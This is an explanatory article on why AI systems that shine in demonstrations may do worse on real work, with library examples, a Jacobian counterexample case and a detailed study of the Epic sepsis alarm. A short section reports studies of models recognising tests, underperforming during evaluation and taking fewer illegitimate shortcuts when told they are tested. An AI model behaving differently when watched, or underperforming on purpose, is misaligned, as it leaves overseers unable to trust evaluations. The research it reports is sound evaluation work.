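# How to test whether an AI system that performs well in a demonstration will perform well on real work

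## What a demonstration proves and what it leaves open

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out what it can do, how dependably it does it, and what changes when people use it. Much of this work now concerns language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and answer requests in writing. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on them, and scholars use those assistants to search the literature, propose ideas, check drafts and review papers. An assistant can perform quite differently in everyday work than in a demonstration, often worse but sometimes better. The question "Does it work?" is too vague to distinguish the two, so narrower terms are useful.

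### The terms, with a library as the example

Suppose a university library is considering paying for an assistant that searches the scholarly literature. The vendor types in a question about vaccine hesitancy, and a dozen relevant papers appear. This is a *demonstration*, which shows what a system can do under conditions that its presenter or tester has arranged. The vendor chose the question and may have tried several others beforehand. *Real-task performance* is how well the work gets done when the intended users apply the system to their own tasks under ordinary conditions. In this example, it is the quality of the reading list a doctoral student has three weeks into a project, after starting with a half-formed question and the wrong search terms.

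The *demonstration gap* is performance under demonstration conditions minus performance on real tasks, measured on the same scale. If the assistant finds 90% of the relevant papers on the vendor's questions, and students using it find 60% on their own questions, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap can't be calculated if the vendor counts papers found while the students rate their satisfaction.

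A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. The library could take 200 questions from published literature reviews and score each assistant by the share of the reviews' references it finds. In *expert review*, qualified people score a system's output, ideally without knowing who or what produced it. Two historians might mark reading lists, some from the assistant and some from a librarian, with the names removed. Testers can sometimes use an existing marking practice. According to Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks*, the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, drawing on decades of experience. A *field trial* is a study in which people do their real work with and without the system, ideally with access assigned at random. The library could give half the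 doctoral students, chosen by lot, access to the assistant for a term, then compare the two groups' reading lists.

All of this needs a *comparator*, something to compare the system with. For the library, this should be the catalogue and web search that students already have, since almost any tool beats having none. The choice of comparator can matter a great deal. In 1987 a US defence research agency ran its first benchmark of automatic speech transcription, and state-of-the-art AI could not outperform what people called "dumb" statistical methods. That result helped cause years of low interest and funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

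How far to trust a score depends partly on its *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability that testers say it measures. A quiz meant to show that an assistant has understood a paper has low construct validity if anyone could guess the answers from the abstract. Such problems are common. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that many used unclear definitions or weak analysis, and that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

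*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places, tasks and times. An assistant that does well on English-language medical papers may do badly on Ottoman legal history. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares the problem to the high jump. An athlete's record of clearing 85% of all attempts does little to predict the next one, because the figure depends on how high the bar was. It is much more useful to know that the athlete can clear anything up to two metres, which also implies failure at three. A benchmark average is like the 85% figure because it depends on how hard the test tasks were. Real tasks tend to be more complex and more varied, so the average usually does little to predict performance on them.

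### Three claims that sound alike

A vendor who tells the library that the assistant "can find the key papers" might mean any of these:

- **Capability:** the system can do this at least once.
- **Reliability:** the system does this at a known, acceptable rate on the tasks that users will bring to it.
- **Uplift:** people get better results with the system than with the comparator.

One genuine success is enough to show that a system has a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such a success as conclusive evidence that the system can do at least that much.

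Establishing that a system is reliable requires a record of many cases, chosen without regard to their outcomes and with the failures included. The safety researcher David Woods, interviewed in Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods*, called reliability "a record from the past". Such a record supports predictions about more cases of the same sort. If a system answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, it should do about as well on further questions from that set, but users' own tasks do not come from the set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes the ability to complete a task from the tendency to attempt it, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence about the tendency.

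Testing for uplift requires human participants, because uplift is a claim about how much a system helps people. Even a reliable system can provide none. An assistant that formats references flawlessly adds nothing for a scholar whose reference manager already does the job. Uplift doesn't always require reliability, either. An assistant whose research ideas are worthless nine times out of ten could still be useful if the scholar can reject each bad one in a minute.

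### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that he found the counterexample with Anthropic's language model Fable 5. This is an unusually clear case of a sufficient demonstration.

The Jacobian conjecture is an old and well-known claim about polynomial maps, which are rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. At each point, the map has a Jacobian determinant, a number computed from its derivatives. Where that number is not zero, the map is invertible nearby, meaning that no two points close together land on the same spot. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on the blog What's new, states the conjecture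 as the claim that a map with this local property everywhere must be invertible as a whole. A counterexample is a polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant but which sends two different points to the same place.

The map that came out of the work with Fable takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

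Anyone can check the collision by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Both inputs therefore have the same output, as does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The remaining step is to expand the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Tao calls the check "an extremely quick verification".

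Nobody had to take the counterexample on trust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check of the map in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Checks in Lean, another such program, had appeared on the day of the announcement. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

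The usual worries about a demonstration don't apply here. The arithmetic comes out the same even if the presenter chose the problem, hid a thousand failures and coached the system throughout. The system can't have memorised the answer from its training text, because no counterexample was known. Blind search is also a poor explanation. The map consists of three polynomials of degree at most seven, and a general degree-seven polynomial in three variables has 120 free coefficients. Tao counts roughly 1,300 equations that must all hold at once, far more than 120, and concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find a counterexample.

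The demonstration settles the claim that a mathematician working with a language model can refute a famous conjecture. This matters partly because a single success can disprove a claim that AI cannot do something. Here, one short formula was enough to disprove a claim in the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published five months earlier. The report had included mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do.

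### What the formula does not tell a working scholar

Checking every line of the map doesn't show how many other conjectures Fable attempted that month, or how often it produced a plausible map that failed. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, and the counterexample is only one success. Errors are also easier to detect in mathematics than in most scholarship. Checking the arithmetic exposes a wrong map within minutes, whereas a literature review that omits the most important paper looks just like one that includes it, and finding the omission may take as long as redoing the review.

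In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, the mathematics blogger Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, the model family to which Fable belongs, a question that same week about whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the premise was wrong because no one had found a counterexample. The model was probably answering from text older than the news. A version that searched the web first might well have answered correctly, but Cook did not say which version he asked. One answer can't establish a success rate or an error rate, but this one shows that a family of models can produce a historic result and, within days, fail an easy reference question about it.

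The counterexample is only slightly more informative about uplift. It allows a rough comparison, since mathematicians without Fable had worked on the problem for a very long time and found no such map. But this is only one problem, and the user was a professional mathematician employed by the company that makes the model. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement also credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Knowing which question to ask may have been a large part of the achievement. Only a trial with graduate students could show how a second-year student would fare with the same model and a less well-chosen problem.

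### Doyle's catch

Engineers noticed the gap between demonstrations and real use well before language models existed. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, observed that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it relatively easy to "demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". In 2016 Woods called this *Doyle's catch*, after the control engineer John Doyle, and applied it to autonomous systems. Real conditions are far from ideal, so a system that works in a demonstration must also be robust enough to work in them.

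Alderson and Doyle argue that getting a function to work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when the scale, the surroundings and the components vary. A prototype that answers every question in the seminar room may therefore be near the beginning of its development, even if it looks finished.

They define a *property* of a *system* as robust if it stays the same under a *set of perturbations*. This definition is useful for planning a test because "robust" means little until somebody specifies all three, along with a measure of "the same". For the library, the system is the assistant plus the student using it, and the property is the share of relevant papers found. The perturbations might include misspelt names, a field that changed its terminology in the 1990s, and sources in Turkish. The assistant could easily find the same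 share of papers when names are misspelt but a smaller share when the sources are in Turkish.

The paper cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which a software fault destroyed on its first flight, as a cautionary example. The backup flight computer failed shortly after launch, and the main one failed moments later for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4, and the new rocket didn't need it in that phase of flight. A scholar who asks a language model to check references that the same model supplied is relying on a similar backup, since the check can fail for the same reason the references were wrong.

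Doyle's catch is an engineering judgement, not a measured law. It gives a reason to expect a gap between a demonstration and real work but no way to calculate its size, and Alderson and Doyle had networks and infrastructure in mind. It also has no bearing on whether the Jacobian map is correct, because idealized conditions can't make a false equation true.

### The evaluation gap

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the closest thing to an official statement of the problem for present-day AI. More than 100 experts helped produce it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They add that such tests often seem to overstate usefulness because they miss the full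 complexity of real tasks.

Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three weaknesses in testing. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to, for instance because multiple-choice formats reward shortcuts. Second, even sound benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, no set of pre-release tests can anticipate every way a system will fail. The evidence for the second weakness includes a study of language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. On uplift, Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that a model's accuracy when it works alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model do together.

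The evidence predates December 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The scores are therefore more outdated than the argument about what tests can predict.

The evaluation gap is a benchmark's failure to predict performance on real work. It is related to the demonstration gap, which is the difference between the demonstrated score and the real one, but the average demonstration gap can be zero even when the benchmark predicts badly. If the library's benchmark overstates the assistant's performance by 20 points for the historians and understates it by 20 points for an equal number of chemists, the errors cancel in the average, but the prediction is still wrong for both departments.

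The demonstration gap can be negative, so the chemists' half of that example is possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that a system may perform much better in real use than in a controlled test, and Bengio and colleagues note experiments in which models underperformed during evaluation. An innocent version could happen at the library. If the benchmark allows one query per question, the assistant might find 55% of the papers, while a librarian who asks follow-up questions and opens the results finds 80% with the same tool. The gap is minus 25 points, and a library that trusted the benchmark would reject a tool its staff could have used.

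## Why success under controlled conditions may not carry over

A demonstration gap can have at least eight causes. Each affects the data differently, so an evaluator who finds a gap can often tell what caused it.

### Choosing what to show

Suppose a system succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so a presenter who makes ten attempts has about a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show. A much worse system, with a success rate of 5%, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if the presenter makes 50 attempts, which may cost very little. An audience that sees only the successful attempt can't tell the two systems apart without knowing how many attempts were made.

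The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a very large number of problems, many of them still open, and AI companies have announced solutions to several. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the systems tried. To make that number known in their own test, Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures in advance. Five AI systems then had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems resolved none.

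That 3% does not measure the undisclosed success rate behind the announcements. Bloom picked the problems that looked hardest and most interesting. The systems had no internet access, only an offline collection of papers dated up to 2022. Every solution also had to be a formal proof in Lean, so a correct argument that the system couldn't translate into Lean counted as a failure. A company that spends more per problem or tries easier problems should do better. But readers of the benchmark can see these conditions and allow for them.

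An evaluator can detect selection by fixing the list of tasks before the first attempt and reporting the result of every task. If the success rate on that list is far lower than the demonstration suggested, the demonstration showed selected results.

### Training on the test

A language model's training text may include the test questions and their answers, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose a system can answer half the questions of a certain kind without having memorised the answers, and a test has 200 of them. If it has memorised the answers to 40, it gets those right along with half of the other 160, and scores 120 out of 200, or 60%. On new questions, its score would fall to 50%. Such a drop reveals contamination, provided that the new questions are no harder than the old ones. Testers can check this by giving both sets to people.

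Developers can get a similar boost without any leak by tuning a system to a test's format and most common topics. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) combines both effects in a simple model, in which a question's power to distinguish between systems is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z). θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best current systems. The function φ peaks when θ equals c, since a question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, can't separate them. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. A question of ideal difficulty with z at 0.8 keeps a fifth of its power.

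Esposito and Zhang assume this formula rather than estimating it from data. It is still useful because it separates two ways a benchmark deteriorates. Systems can improve until the old questions are too easy, which leaves the scores accurate but uninformative, or the questions can leak, which makes the scores too high.

A problem that looks unsolved may already have a published answer. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten Erdős problems that they settled by finding published solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI system that screened 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's website, after which experts checked the results. The experts classed 13 problems as addressed, five with solutions that seemed new and eight with solutions already in the literature. The count of five is uncertain, because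 *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives four as the number of open problems solved in a study of 700.

Finding a forgotten proof and proving something new are different abilities, and the figure of 13 out of 700 does not measure either one. Finding forgotten proofs is valuable, and a library might care about it more than any other ability.

One remedy is to use problems whose answers exist but have never been public. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, whose contributors supplied problems from their own research with unpublished proofs. In its second round, 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade from expert referees who did not know which system had written each answer. This is good evidence that AI systems can solve research mathematics problems even when the answers have not been published.

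### Prepared inputs

A demonstration usually starts from a question that someone has already made workable. Suppose a doctoral student comes up with a workable question 60% of the time, and the assistant answers 90% of workable questions well and none of the others. A demonstration with prepared questions would show a 90% success rate, but the student would get a good answer only 54% of the time.

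Erdős problem 741 shows how much framing can matter. Part of it concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which mathematicians define in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI agent (a system that works through many steps on its own) disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while it is still open under a third. A mathematician who wants to know whether Erdős was right must first decide what he meant. For the 68 conjectures, Bloom chose the version that best captured the spirit of each problem, so even the 3% score was achieved on inputs he had prepared.

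Benchmarks seldom test how a model handles a badly framed request. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited eleven benchmarks of qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following. Of the four built around interaction with a user, only one, Rifts, earned full marks for measuring whether a model clarifies an unclear request.

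An evaluator can measure how much an expert's tidying of the wording helps by giving the system each task twice, once as the user first worded it and once as the expert revised it, and comparing the success rates.

### Scores that stand in for the goal

Testers often can't measure the real goal, so they measure something close to it. They might treat passed software tests as a sign of good code, or fluent prose as a sign of careful reading. Such a stand-in may work well until people use it to choose or train systems. After that, any change that raises the score gets rewarded, even if it does nothing for the goal. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

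*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems scored well but disappointed in use. In one, American health programmes chose patients for extra care with an algorithm that predicted each patient's future cost and used it as a measure of need. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of automatic enrolments instead of 17.7%. Better predictions of cost would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong target.

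In one study, about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed contained a known type of security weakness. Tests of whether code runs correctly don't check for such weaknesses. Language models have also written fluent, convincing scholarly text that cited nonexistent works.

An evaluator can check a stand-in by measuring the real goal on a sample of outputs, even if that is slow and expensive, and seeing whether higher scores on the stand-in go with better results. If a new version of the library's assistant returns longer reading lists but the number of relevant papers doesn't increase, list length is a bad stand-in.

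### Long tasks

A system that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time will usually succeed in a demonstration of one step, but its chance of completing a twenty-step task is only about 36% (0.95^20). This calculation assumes that every step matters, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them.

Correcting errors makes a large difference. If the system fixes half of its errors, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the rate for the whole task rises to 60%. If it fixes 80%, the rates are 99% and 82%. But checking can also introduce errors. If the system fixes half of its errors but also spoils 3% of the steps it had got right, the rate per step is 94.65% and the rate for the whole task is 33%, slightly lower than with no checking.

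Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks, which can raise the share of tasks that succeed. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 tasks of 20 steps each, and 95 go perfectly while five go wrong at every step. The average success rate per step is 95%, and 95% of the tasks succeed, whereas multiplying the per-step rate over 20 steps would predict 36%. Success on long tasks therefore has to be measured on whole tasks, because multiplying per-step rates can badly overestimate or underestimate it.

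Bengio and colleagues listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems in early 2026. Such findings can go out of date quickly, since a modest improvement in correcting errors greatly improves performance on long tasks. Some systems already correct their own work, including Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that generates, checks and revises proofs. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

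Errors are easiest to repair when an outside check takes little effort. If a dependable checker allows three independent tries at each of the twenty steps, the chance of finishing without an error exceeds 99%. Lean can check proofs this way, but it can't supply a missing idea, as the low scores on the 68 conjectures show. Literature reviews have no comparable check, so a system that works reliably on a proof for three days may still go wrong in an afternoon of reading.

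A success rate that falls as tasks get longer is a sign that success in a demonstration may not carry over to real work. A tester can also plant an error halfway through a task and see whether the system finds it.

### Other places, populations and times

A system can learn patterns that hold only where its data came from. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite programs that learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The programs learned to recognize which hospital had supplied the image, marks left by the scanner and how the patient was positioned, and they failed on images from elsewhere. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had learned from a small number of invented cases and the preferences of a single institution. Clinicians reportedly found some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect". A widely used sepsis alarm did worse at an outside hospital than in its developer's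 tests.

A system's score can fall in a new setting just because the mix of questions is different. Suppose the library's assistant finds 90% of the relevant papers for questions in medicine and 50% for questions in history. If the test set is 80% medicine and 20% history, the average is 82%. If the library's own questions are 40% medicine and 60% history, the average is 66%. The evaluator can check for this by reporting each subject separately. If the rates for medicine and history hold steady, only the mix has changed, but if they fall too, the system is doing worse on the new material.

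Demonstration results can also become outdated as fields adopt new terms and vendors update their products. The best protection is to test the system on recent tasks from real users. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes one way to do this, in which a new model continues conversations that people had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations because they are private. A library would therefore have to collect questions from its own readers, with their consent.

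### Users and workflow

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a system's behaviour in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including who the users are. They imagine two hospitals that run the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other requires it to ask about medical history, medicines and allergies before answering. A question about drug interactions will get different answers at the two hospitals, and testing M alone could not predict the difference.

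Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models in four set-ups, using 180 transcripts. One set-up instructed the model to help users check its answers. The instruction raised one model to the maximum score for such help but had no measurable effect on another. Evaluators therefore need to test the combination of model and set-up that people will actually use. Existing benchmarks are of little use for measuring help with checking. When the researchers extended their audit to 16 benchmarks, they found none that scored whether an answer helps the user verify it.

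The user also has to supply the right facts, understand the answer and decide whether to trust it. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers relied on six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. A search in a legal database would have shown that they weren't. But a knowledgeable user can get good results from a mediocre system by rephrasing a question or spotting a wrong answer.

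An evaluator can isolate problems with how people use a system by comparing the system alone, people alone, and people with the system on the same tasks. If the system does well alone but people do little better with it than without it, the problem is probably in how they use it.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to label transcripts as one or the other, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, and models don't always do better in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and that merely telling a model about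 the test made no significant difference. But the effect varies by model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which one added line about testing cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking illegitimate shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%.

### Mondal and Bhardwaj's 28 cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a shorter list of causes. They trace the failures in education, health care, software and law to three habits of evaluation:

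- **Proxy displacement:** evaluators treat a convenient score as a valid measure of something more complex, without evidence that it is one.
- **Temporal collapse:** evaluators mistake performance in the moment, or with the AI's help, for lasting ability.
- **Distributional concealment:** evaluators let a good average hide failures among particular groups or in particular settings.

Twenty of the cases fall under these headings, and the health-cost algorithm falls under two. Proxy displacement is the problem of scores that stand in for the real goal, and distributional concealment is largely the problem of results that don't carry over to other places and populations. Temporal collapse is new because it concerns what happens to the user over time. For example, beginners learning to program with Copilot sometimes changed their code to fit its suggestions, or followed a wrong suggestion and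 then spent a long time searching for the bug without success. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms after two or three weeks, but the evidence for a meaningful benefit over longer periods is weak and mixed.

Their remedy is to measure *utility*, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal as a result of using the system:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a set of measurements, such as decision quality or how much a person remembers, for a given user, goal, setting and time. Mondal and Bhardwaj keep the measurements separate because a single total could hide a loss in one behind a gain in another. C(before) can be either the person's ability before ever using the system, which shows lasting change, or their unaided ability at the same point in time, which shows how much the system helps during use.

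In the library, suppose a student finds 50% of the relevant papers in October, before getting access to the assistant. In December the student finds 70% with it and 55% without it. The assistant adds 15 percentage points in December, and the student's unaided score has risen by five since October. That rise may not be due to the assistant, because doctoral students improve anyway. If students without access went from 50% to 60% over the same term, the assistant may have reduced this student's improvement by five points. The formula gives the effect of the system only if C(before) is a fair estimate of what would have happened without it. For lasting change, making that estimate requires a comparison group.

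Some of the cases are worries rather than measured failures. One is only that studies of tutoring software seldom check whether learning transfers to new problems, and another is an inference from research on memory that AI summaries could weaken recall. The introduction describes the sepsis alarm as a failure, but the table of cases lists its accuracy as reasonable. Many of the cases involve systems that are now several years old.

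A bigger limitation is how Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases. They collected examples of high scores followed by disappointing results, so every case has a gap. Twenty-eight failures would be alarming among 40 deployments and reassuring among 40,000, and we can't tell from the collection which is closer. Companies that present only their successes create the same problem, because they also leave out the total. Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap "systematic, cross-domain, and recurring". The cases do show that it recurs and crosses domains, but not how common it is. They are also good evidence of how gaps arise, since one well-documented failure is enough to show that a mechanism is real.

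Mondal and Bhardwaj also answer the objection that better benchmarks would solve the problem. They welcome harder and newer tests, but point out that making a test harder does not turn cost into a measure of need. This seems right, since new questions address contamination but not most of the other mechanisms. Their claim that a good benchmark score is necessary for usefulness in high-stakes settings is less convincing, because a benchmark can also understate what people achieve with a system.

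### Matching causes with checks

A field trial can show that a system performs worse on real work than it did in a demonstration, but it may not show why, because several causes may contribute. To identify them, the evaluator changes one condition at a time and holds the rest fixed.

| Cause | Design feature that detects it |
|---|---|
| Selection of what is shown | Fix the tasks and the number of attempts in advance, and report every result |
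| Training on the test | Add new or unpublished tasks of matched difficulty, and compare scores on old and new |
| Prepared inputs | Run each task in the user's own first wording and again in an expert's version |
| Scores that stand in for the goal | Measure the real goal on a sample, and check that it rises with the score |
| Long tasks | Score whole tasks of different lengths, and plant errors to test recovery |
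| Other places, populations and times | Test on recent local tasks, and report each site, group and period separately |
| Users and workflow | Compare people alone, the system alone, and people with the system in its actual set-up |
| Recognition of the test | Vary only what the model is told about the test, and compare its behaviour with matched real use |

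## A hospital alarm scored in two ways

The sepsis alarm in Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection did worse at an outside hospital than in its developer's tests, and researchers have tested it many times since. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss cases. The alarm, called the Epic Sepsis Model, is part of Epic Systems' patient-record software, which more than half of American hospitals use. It is a statistical model, not a language model. Every 15 or 20 minutes it uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold their hospital has chosen.

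Published accuracy figures for the model range from slightly worse than a coin toss to excellent. Part of that range comes from an improved second version, but much of the rest comes from evaluators' decisions about what to count.

### Four measures of an alarm

The best-known test took place at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The first version of the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis.

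*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 83%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. A nurse who has just received an alert cares most about the predictive value, which depends heavily on how common sepsis is. On a ward where half the patients had sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a predictive value of 66%.

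The fourth measure is the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan result of 0.63 means that the model would rank the patient with sepsis higher in about 63% of such pairs, not that it diagnosed 63% of patients correctly.

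The AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no hospital would use, and it doesn't account for how many alerts the staff have time to answer. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a case study with data from 85,160 patient encounters at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, found that a model with a higher AUROC can make a less effective warning system when staff time is limited.

### Version 1 and the developer's reply

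Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), who included an Epic employee, ran an early outside test at five hospitals in Colorado. Their paper, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, reports an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the warning score already in use there. Of the patients whom the model flagged, 44% had sepsis. This isn't directly comparable with Michigan's 12%, because Bennett and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, which put it at 18% of stays, compared with 7% at Michigan. The model's score typically crossed the threshold seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

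According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan researchers calculated that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that, for the same model and patients, the number rose to 109 if staff went back to a patient every time the score was high, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

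In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the study's researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before use and had picked a low threshold. Epic argued that a low threshold suits a rapid-response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. This is a fair point about the number of false alarms. Epic's own early figures, given in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), show the predictive value rising from 16% at a threshold of 4% to 50% at a threshold of 40%. But the threshold can't explain an AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. EHRIntelligence also reports a study in which a higher threshold reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and further delayed warnings that were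 already late.

The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and both sides cited that number. The researchers considered 183 of 2,552 a poor return, while Epic saw 183 people whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both readings are correct, and an evaluator can combine them. Staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged patients to find the 183, or about 38 for each one.

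### Scores from before treatment

An alarm is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, changing only when they stopped collecting scores. In the strictest test, they stopped at the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

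| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, which then "predicts" what the doctor has already noticed. Researchers call this *label leakage*. It could affect most cases, since in 85% of the stays with sepsis the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspects the data encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

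Leakage is probably not the whole explanation, because early predictions are harder for any model, with fewer test results to go on. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off to the first sign of treatment. Version 1's AUROC fell by 0.15, so more than half of its drop may come from the difficulty of the task. The cause hardly matters to the hospital, because the scores were no better than guesses when a warning would have helped most.

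The alerts were also poorly timed in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in two emergency departments. The model raised alerts in 7,183 encounters (single visits or stays). Of those patients, 31% had sepsis at some point in the encounter, but under 8% developed it within six hours after the alert. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

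### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had retrained it this way. Version 2 was live, and version 1 ran silently on the same patients.

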